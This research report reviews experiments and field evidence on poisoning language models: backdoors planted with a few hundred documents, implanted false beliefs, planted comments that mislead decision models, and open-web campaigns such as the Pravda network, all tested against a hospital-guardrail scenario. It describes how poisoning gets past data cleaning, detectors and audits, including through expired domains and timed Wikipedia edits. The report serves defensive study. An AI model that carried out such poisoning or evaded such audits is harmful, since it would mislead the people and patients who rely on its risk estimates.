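Standard data cleaning removes a lot of text but doesn't target poison. Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments on web pages and ran the pages through an open-source cleaning process. 5.5% of the pages with planted comments got through, compared with 7.2% of the pages with ordinary comments. Having another model rewrite the text removed attacks that relied on unnatural strings but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims. Contextualization, which is also a form of rewriting, would preserve such claims by design.

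Dedicated detectors have not done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three methods for finding unusual text in a dataset with about 2% poison, and most versions of these methods found none of the poisoned examples. This is unsurprising if an attacker writes records that resemble ordinary ones.

Draganov and colleagues gave the defenders much more help, but none of the 11 defenses they tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. These included a filter designed with exact knowledge of how the attack worked, and rewriting every answer with a different model. A classifier trained on examples of the poison identified the correct one of five datasets only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of these tests favored the attacker by poisoning all the training data, but the defenders also knew more than they would in practice.

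Other methods look for a cause that explains the whole dataset. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a written instruction that could have led a model to produce the data. In standard tests with a hidden trait, their method reliably recovered an instruction that named the trait. This task is similar to that of Scientist AI's Explainer but easier, because a single instruction did produce the data.

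Developers can also audit the trained model. Draganov and colleagues found that such audits sometimes detected their attack, but less often when a password activated it. Ordinary tests of ability cannot replace these audits, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models in the study by Hu, Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model.

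Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, recommends tamper-proof records of everything that goes into training. Developers could use them to filter the data before training or guide later audits. The records would make it harder for an employee or hacker to add data secretly. They would do less against a vendor whose reports enter the dataset openly, though they would help investigators trace a bad forecast to those reports. The certified defenses from learning theory could offer stronger protection, but nobody has made them practical for models of this size.

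### What a poisoned predictor has learned

These experiments show that a system can acquire a backdoor without having any goals. The models in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues had only learned to predict text. They predicted gibberish after the trigger because gibberish followed it in their training data. That prediction was accurate about the data but wrong about how people normally write, and further training on the same data would only have reinforced it.

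None of these experiments used the Scientist AI objective, which could help in some cases. If every document containing the trigger came from a few websites, a predictor with reliable source labels could attribute the gibberish to those websites and ignore the trigger elsewhere. The experiments with Michael suggest that networks readily learn how data associated with one name differ from the rest. This is useful to Scientist AI for predicting what Michael would say, but dangerous if the name also changes the probability it assigns to a statement being true.

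The planted behaviors are also very different from a coordinated falsehood about harm. Hospital staff would notice if a guardrail produced gibberish or switched to German. To get a faulty pump update installed, a vendor needs the predictor to assign a low but believable probability to the statement "this update will injure a patient", not just to what an engineer would say about it. The false comparisons planted by Zhang and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues are the closest examples. But the poisoning changed which sentence a model assigned a higher probability as text, and neither team measured a separate probability of truth.

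The agent experiments are also relevant to LawZero's plan to fine-tune existing language models, because they show that extensive clean training doesn't necessarily remove what an attacker planted earlier. However, none of that training used contextualized data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own models to learn when such attacks work. LawZero could do this with its planned small models, which are under 10 billion parameters and within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. It could plant a known trigger in the web text or the contextualized records and measure whether the trigger changes the predictor's estimates of harm.

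## Experiments on whether models separate claims from facts and stay calibrated

The backdoor experiments show that a few hundred planted documents can change an ordinary network. Whether a Scientist AI would resist better depends partly on how networks learn, which mathematics alone can't establish. Its network would have to learn from "source S said X" without starting to treat X as true, and become less confident when its data are bad. So far, the evidence on both points comes from models that weren't trained to separate claims from facts.

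### What ordinary predictors absorb from text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, made the models notably more misaligned. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

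The models could have behaved this way without acquiring goals. A predictor continuing an AI system's side of a conversation has to predict what such a system would do, and documents about AI are evidence of that. But the result is a problem for anyone who uses the model as an AI system, because the models came to behave as the documents described. Contextualization is meant to prevent this by recording such documents as things that people wrote about AI.

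If documents about well-behaved AI also lowered the harm estimates of a predictor used as a guardrail, an adversary could use documents that never mention pumps to make every proposal from the hospital's maintenance agent look safer. The misalignment scores don't measure this effect, but LawZero could test for it with the same kind of documents.

Text can also convey a belief indirectly. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that such training shifted three small open models toward expecting negative treatment in all 15 comparisons, and toward answering "I don't know" in 14 of them. In one set of comparisons, accuracy on ordinary factual questions fell by 1.5 to 5.5 points, which may be chance. Contextualization may not catch beliefs conveyed this way, because the design requires a separate truth variable only for claims that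 a source asserts. If a text describes a nurse sighing with relief after a pump is installed, the design doesn't require a variable for "the pump is safe", though the Explainer could still propose that claim as the reason for the sigh.

Other researchers have deliberately implanted false beliefs in models. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one model writes many documents that take a false statement for granted, and researchers train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply such beliefs take hold. They checked whether the trained model used the false statement in related reasoning, whether it kept to the statement when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for genuine knowledge. The implanted beliefs often behaved much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts were brittle. A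 false claim about one vendor's pump contradicts no basic facts, so it would probably be among the easier beliefs to implant.

### Whether networks learn which sources to trust

The source labels on contextualized records help only if networks learn which sources are reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues found evidence that they can. They fine-tuned models on definitions that each carried one of two meaningless tags. Only the definitions with one of these tags agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data. The models later absorbed new definitions better if those definitions carried the tag that had been reliable, even though nothing else in the data confirmed them.

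This is encouraging for contextualization, because ordinary training produced the effect without anyone telling the models which tag to trust. But a vendor could also build up a good record by setting up a testing laboratory that publishes 50 correct reports on products nobody disputes. A predictor that starts with a uniform prior on the laboratory's accuracy would then assign a probability of 51/52, or 98%, to the next report being correct. If that report calls a faulty pump update safe, the predictor's estimated chance of a fault drops from 10% to about 0.2%, and the hospital installs the update.

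*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao et al., 2025) reports experiments in which each document's web address was placed before its text for most of pretraining. The models reached the same performance with less data, and adding an address to the prompt could then influence their output. Wikipedia's address made harmful text less likely, and an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to general-knowledge questions. The models had therefore learned what kind of text to expect from how an address looks, even if it was new to them. If a Scientist AI learned to judge reliability in the same way, an attacker might benefit from inventing a respectable-sounding source, without first building a record of reliability. However, the experiments with addresses in prompts did not test whether a model learns more from a training document with a respectable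 label.

### No published test of contextualization

As of late November 2026, LawZero's research list included no test of contextualization. One paper on the list tests whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed, but this has little bearing on whether they separate claims from facts.

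No such test exists yet, partly because Bengio and colleagues published the requirements for contextualization only in July 2026. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

### False claims in the input

Several experiments have measured how models answer questions when their input contains a false claim. These attacks poison the input but don't change the model's weights. In the hospital example, the vendor would put the claim in the release notes that the predictor reads before estimating the risk. The hospital could remove the claim and ask again, which it can't do with a claim the predictor learned in training.

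*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how a single statement placed before a factual question affects a model's accuracy. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.4% of the questions correctly without an added statement and 22.4% after a false one. Every model tested also became less accurate after a true statement, and accuracy fell even when the added text was the model's own earlier answer. A Bayesian reasoner would learn nothing from hearing its own answer again, so the models were doing something other than weighing testimony. Labeling the statement's source might not be enough to correct this.

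Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, measured confidence as well as accuracy. They tested four commercial "decision models", which return a choice and a probability without writing out any reasoning. This makes them similar in form to a guardrail that estimates harm in a single step. TypeSafe AI trains two of the models specifically to give calibrated probabilities.

Each of the 1,440 tasks showed a web page with some records, a comment from an outside person and a few buttons. In one task, the records gave A as 2 and B as 3, and the model had to click "True" if A was greater than B and "False" otherwise. The researchers left the records unchanged and planted one of two kinds of comment. One kind gave a false conclusion, that the comparison had been verified as true. The other gave a false interpretation, that A stood for −2 and B for −3, which would make "True" the correct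 answer.

On clean pages, the models chose correctly between 79% and 96% of the time, and their calibration errors were all below 4%. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into 15 groups by confidence. With planted comments, it rose in every case:

| Model | Planted comment | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | False conclusion | 37% | 83% | 47% |
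| Jev 1.13 | False interpretation | 37% | 76% | 41% |
| Jev 1.14 | False conclusion | 80% | 86% | 7% |
| Jev 1.14 | False interpretation | 27% | 80% | 53% |
| Luna Decisions | False conclusion | 34% | 79% | 46% |
| Luna Decisions | False interpretation | 45% | 55% | 12% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | False conclusion | 43% | 89% | 47% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | False interpretation | 40% | 79% | 39% |

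A hospital that checked calibration only on clean pages would have had no warning of this. Resistance to one kind of claim also may not extend to another. The newer version of Jev was much better than its predecessor at rejecting false conclusions, but worse at rejecting false interpretations.

Mean confidence fell in seven of the eight cases, but always by less than accuracy did. The largest fall, from 77% to 55%, came when Luna Decisions, an OpenAI model, read false interpretations. That drop would have given users some reason to doubt its answers. Jev 1.13's confidence gave less warning. It answered 1,365 tasks correctly on clean pages, but false conclusions made it answer 838 of these wrongly, 631 of them with at least 80% confidence. A rule that rejected answers below 80% would have stopped only about a quarter of these errors. Raising the threshold did not reliably help, and could increase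 the share of errors among the answers that passed.

Across all models and both kinds of comment, the planted comments lowered the probability of the correct choice in 87% to 99% of the tasks that a model had originally answered correctly. A guardrail could therefore estimate the risk with and without the vendor's text, and ask a technician to look whenever the two estimates differ greatly. This would also flag useful evidence, since a genuine test report should change the estimate.

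### When skill makes the attack work

False conclusions misled the models more often on hard tasks, apparently because the models couldn't work out the answer in one step and used the one they were given. False interpretations misled them more often on easy tasks, because the models correctly calculated the answer from the wrong numbers. A more capable predictor might therefore be better at rejecting a false conclusion but also better at drawing the conclusion an attacker wants from false evidence. The vendor's forged test reports work through false evidence, since they never have to mention the probability of injury.

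Instructions to the models had mixed results. When Li and colleagues told Jev 1.13 to ignore outside information, the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen answer fell from 62% to 10%. But a guardrail usually needs outside information to assess a risk. Telling the model to weigh the comment cautiously against the records made false conclusions succeed less often (44% instead of 62%) but false interpretations succeed more often (67% instead of 61%). The comment already had its own labelled region on the page, so the models could have identified it as an outsider's claim. But they had not been trained to treat such claims as Scientist AI is supposed to, so the result is better evidence about labels alone than about contextualization.

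Switching to a general model that reasoned briefly helped much more. On a sample of 48 tasks, the researchers compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a general model built on the same base. With the standard instructions, attacks succeeded 61% of the time against Luna Decisions, 35% against GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, and 17% against GPT-6 Luna when it reasoned for about 30 tokens on average. Switching models therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. With reasoning and an instruction to be cautious, GPT-6 Luna answered 96% of the poisoned inputs correctly. Its answers took almost two seconds instead of about 0.3, a delay that would hardly matter for a pump update.

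This result supports part of the Scientist AI design. Bengio and colleagues compare a single pass through the network to fast intuition, and using the Explainer to slower, step-by-step thought. A guardrail that always used the Explainer might resist planted claims better than one that answered directly. In these tasks, however, the true records were on the same page as the false comment, so a model could find the error by comparing the two. If the vendor has forged the only test reports in the training data, a model that reasons for longer still has nothing reliable to check them against.

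### Wrong labels in the training data

Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, measured calibration after corrupting the training data. They gave some training examples randomly chosen wrong labels, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared training with and without clipping, which limits how far any single example can change the model.

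With 10% of the labels wrong, the clipped model had a calibration error of 0.09 on correctly labelled examples and 0.74 on mislabelled ones. The second figure compares the model's answers with the wrong labels. It is high because the model mostly didn't adopt those labels and gave other answers with high confidence, so it doesn't show that the model was badly calibrated about the truth.

When 30% of the labels were wrong, the clipped model's calibration error on the mislabelled examples was 0.62, compared with 0.34 for the model without clipping. The model without clipping had the lower error because it had memorized wrong labels. On test questions it was right only 68.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the clipped model. A developer who chose between them by measuring calibration against the corrupted labels would have picked the less accurate model.

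Gollapudi and colleagues also measured overall calibration in a smaller comparison. Without clipping, adding wrong labels to 10% of the data raised the calibration error from 0.032 to 0.070 and lowered test accuracy from 80.4% to 77.6%. The model became underconfident because the wrong labels contradicted the patterns in the rest of the data. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence for a guardrail, since it would lead to more blocked updates and more questions to technicians. But this effect depends on the errors being random. A vendor's false reports all err in the same direction, and if few honest reports contradict them, there is little conflict in the data to lower the predictor's confidence.

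Even when no labels were wrong, clipping raised the calibration error from 0.032 to 0.120 and made the model overconfident, although test accuracy improved slightly. Developers who limit the influence of unusual records to protect against poisoning could therefore make a guardrail overconfident.

Another of their results shows that selecting training data can make a model overconfident. The researchers identified the roughly 15% of training examples that clipping had affected most often, excluding those they had deliberately mislabelled. Many were ambiguous. When they removed both these examples and the wrong labels, the model without clipping had a calibration error of 0.057, compared with 0.032 when these examples were kept. The share of answers with more than 93% confidence rose from about 23% to over 53%. Accuracy also rose by about a point, so a test of accuracy alone would have favored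 the reduced dataset.

A vendor could have a similar effect by withholding borderline test results. Every remaining record would be correct, but the training data would contain few cases that warrant uncertainty, and the predictor's estimates could move toward 0% or 100%. A 1% threshold is especially sensitive to such a shift. The evidence comes from one small model and 1,536 training examples, so it is a reason to test larger predictors, not an estimate of the effect's size.

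### Testing the Scientist AI premises

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of their assumptions about meaning. One compares pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a claim or a fact, such as "an engineer called this pump safe" and "this pump is safe". Others check whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether they respect contradiction and logical consequence. Developers can also ask factual questions in fields where the training data contain almost only claims, and inspect what the Explainer proposes.

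Most of these tests would be relevant to poisoning only if they included an adversary. LawZero could plant 250 documents in which an invented laboratory calls an invented pump safe, then train two networks of the same size on the same text, using contextualized records and the new objective for only one of them. Both networks should assign a probability near 1 to the laboratory having called the pump safe. If contextualization works, the network trained with it should raise its probability that the pump is safe only as far as the laboratory's track record justifies. The researchers could then vary that track record, falsely attribute the claims to a trusted laboratory, or mark some of the claims as factual observations to imitate an error in the contextualizer.

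Asking a network the same question in two languages could also reveal some attacks. If the planted documents are all in English, a network that has learned the claim only as a pattern of English words may answer differently in French. A network that represents the claim's meaning in the same way across languages would give the same answer in both, whether or not it is correct.

LawZero could also use its planned fine-tuning of existing models to study poisoning. Researchers could start from a model with a known implanted belief and measure how much of that belief remains after training on contextualized data.

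Testing confidence is harder, because the paper defines caution by comparing the predictor with the posterior, which nobody can calculate for real data. In a small simulated world, researchers could calculate the posterior exactly and would also know the true probabilities. Suppose an update has a true risk of 10%, forged reports lower the posterior to 0.7%, and the trained predictor outputs 0.8%. The predictor is 0.1 percentage points from the posterior, its target, but 9.2 points from the true risk. Reporting both gaps would show whether an error came from training or from the data.

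The same simulation could test the proposed component that estimates the predictor's own error. To protect patients in this example, the component would have to respond both to the distance from the posterior and to signs that someone had shaped the records, such as a set of reports all from new laboratories.

Researchers could also use simulated predictors to test C_bad, the factor by which training can make dangerous predictors more common. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar losses and checking whether danger is linked to quantities that training responds to, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss. A strong link would suggest that C_bad is large. Researchers could run this test on clean data and again after planting a trigger that always appears with harmless outcomes. If the link became much stronger, an adversary who planted such a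 trigger would weaken the part of the safety case that is supposed to hold even before the predictor matches the posterior.

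## Attempts to shape training data on the open web

The researchers who ran the poisoning experiments controlled the training data, but an attacker on the open web has to get records into a dataset that somebody else collects. Several groups openly try to do this, and text that a government scripted for its own citizens has probably already changed the output of commercial models. The pump vendor would need to covertly change a single answer, and evidence of that kind of attack is much harder to find.

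### What a place in the dataset used to cost

Most earlier work on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would gain that ability and what it would cost.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain several hundred million captioned images. Researchers bought a few expired domains, served nothing harmful from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of LAION-400M)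 made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but training datasets use snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in it, even if an editor reverts the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that edits timed this way could alter 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. They expected bans and limits on editing to prevent an attack on that scale, but a vendor might need to alter only one article.

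Dataset builders fixed part of this problem by adding cryptographic hashes, which show whether a file has changed, to six of the datasets. The most popular download tool also gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released later had no hashes. Checking hashes also rejects files with harmless changes. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended randomizing the snapshot order or adding a delay to give editors time to catch bad edits. Editors catch half of them within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

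A hash can show that a page has not changed since somebody indexed it, but it cannot detect a page that was false from the start. The web as a whole also has no trusted original to compare with.

### A news network with few readers

The best-known campaign on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes hundreds of news aggregators that target more than eighty countries and regions, largely through machine translation. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* reports that the lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted over 3.7 million articles, most of them recycled from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. Danshyna's *Don’t ask ChatGPT* reports that the French agency VIGINUM traced the network to an IT company in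 Russian-occupied Crimea.

Hardly anyone seems to read these sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 daily visitors for one of them, which suggests that such a large operation is aimed at search engines and web crawlers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

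Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) concluded in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the strategy was working. Their employer NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

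A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reported a much lower figure. Academic researchers in Britain and Switzerland put 13 prompts to four chatbots, several times each, and judged all 416 answers by hand. Only 5% supported a false claim. Another 8% or so cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

### Why the audits disagree

Five of those 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five copied details so obscure that nobody had debunked them. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the obscure ones. The academic team therefore blames data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. They also criticize NewsGuard for keeping its full list of prompts private, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for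 failing to separate claims that a chatbot repeated from claims that it flagged as disinformation. Their own evidence is also limited, because all 416 answers came from only 13 prompts.

The 2026 audits differ even more. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions about data voids, and both models it tested repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of answers. Greene and Shapiro (2026) instead aimed for breadth in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. A study by the think tank Demos falls between these two and covers claims from one sanctioned Russian organization. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported those claims, and another 31% used them without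 naming their source.

| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33.55% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts, from widely debunked to obscure | 5% |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organization | About 17% |
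| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Under 10% |

Suppose a chatbot repeats 70% of false claims in data voids and 2% of false claims that good sources cover. Its measured rate would be 70% if all of an audit's questions were about data voids, 36% if half were, and 8.8% if a tenth were. The real audits also tested different models at different times, but the choice of questions alone could produce most of the gap between their results.

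They also count different things. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim it found only on Russian state-aligned sites. The answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as a repetition, although it resembles what contextualization is meant to achieve. Answers to the same question from Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral, ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all answers.

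The broad audit is the better guide for ordinary questions about Ukraine, and its results are reassuring. A guardrail for hospital pumps is closer to GDI's case, because few people write about any one pump model.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together, although the academic team treats them as alternatives. A void explains why a chatbot used a planted page but leaves open why somebody planted it. The team acknowledges that people can create voids, for instance by inventing an event that reliable outlets have no reason to cover.

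### Live search is not training

Many of these answers came from chatbots that search the web before they reply. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Although the post's title refers to training data, that speed suggests the chatbots found the ranking through live search, because developers do not retrain their models within a day.

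A false claim on a page found by live search enters the model's input, like the planted comments in the decision-model experiments. How the software handles the page matters a great deal. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that when the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 propaganda-based questions to six chatbots and four search engines, the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false stories. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

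Operators can also block a bad site from live search. GDI tried this with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 against 13), possibly because other sites had already copied the claims. The test was too small to detect a modest effect.

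Blocking a site after training does not remove what a model has learned from it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the training text for openly available models. It found 37 English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The later figure is equivalent to only 0.002% of a monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages. However, it is about 160 times the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in a model in laboratory tests. The comparison is loose, because many Pravda articles compete with honest reports of the same events.

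DFRLab expects these articles to skew future models' answers, but it could not test this. The model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, learned from data that ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results:

- Given the opening of a 2023 article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, from the Russian state outlet RT, the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times.
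- Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.
- Many pages from a pro-Chinese network were empty in the archive, because their text loads through scripts that the crawler does not run.

An article can therefore be in the archive without ending up in a model. Even if a model recites the article perfectly, that does not show that it treats the article's claim as true, since a pure predictor *should* continue an RT article the way RT wrote it. DFRLab's test can't distinguish this kind of prediction from a change in the probability the model assigns to the laboratories existing.

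### Text scripted by a government

The best evidence that interested parties have changed models through training data comes from ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese state-scripted and state-selected news with CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl. Over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the dataset, shared long passages with this news, but the share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

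To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state news shifted its answers in the same direction, but less. Without this comparison, the shift might only reflect Chinese text being more favorable to China, whoever wrote it.

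The evidence on commercial models is less direct, since their developers do not publish the training data. Several of these models correctly completed 3% to almost 10% of phrases typical of state media when given the first half. Research assistants also compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to prompts in two languages, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that did not concern China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favorably in the local language where the press was less free. Each result could have another cause, but together they make a strong case that state control of the media influences these models' answers.

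Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will start to pursue it deliberately. Either way, it is hard for contextualization to handle. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A record may correctly name a blogger as the publisher of one of the others even though a government office wrote the text, so the predictor may mistake thousands of copies for independent reports. Censorship makes this worse by removing critical articles that might have contradicted the copies.

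### Sabotage, and AI systems as authors

Some people want to damage AI models in general. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes a project called Poison Fountain, which in January 2026 began asking website owners to add hidden links to pages of faulty computer code. The project states on its website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, a source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. It is unclear how many websites take part or whether developers can filter the code out.

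This threat is different from the pump vendor's. Faulty code might make a predictor worse at judging whether software will fail, including the software in a pump update. But the project has been publicly announced, and developers can look for general damage with ordinary tests. Those tests would probably miss a change to a single answer.

AI systems already write some of the hostile text. The Pravda network uses AI tools to produce its material, according to DFRLab, and InternetUA reports that OpenAI blocked accounts that were using ChatGPT to write content for influence campaigns and were linked to Rybar, another Russian network. People chose the message in these cases, so they are not examples of a malign AI shaping its successors' data, but the AI tools do make large campaigns cheaper. Machine translation also weakens one of the tests proposed for Scientist AI, asking the same question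 in two languages, because a campaign can plant its claim in both.

### Attacks that would leave little trace

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one match in one dataset, a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements, and none in a sample from LAION-400M.

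This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dataset contains a quiet attack, and a search like this would detect one attack in ten. Finding nothing lowers the probability to

(0.20 × 0.9) / (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80) ≈ 18.4%.

The search also covered only one method of attack. It would have missed a vendor who published false reports on a website that the vendor had always owned.

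The audits have a similar limit, because they start from claims that somebody has already identified as propaganda. Researchers could study the Pravda network because it publishes millions of articles and gives crawlers an index of them. A vendor who publishes 300 plausible test reports gives auditors no such list, and fact-checking would not expose reports that are true but selectively published. Somebody would have to test the pumps to discover that the predictor's answer is wrong.
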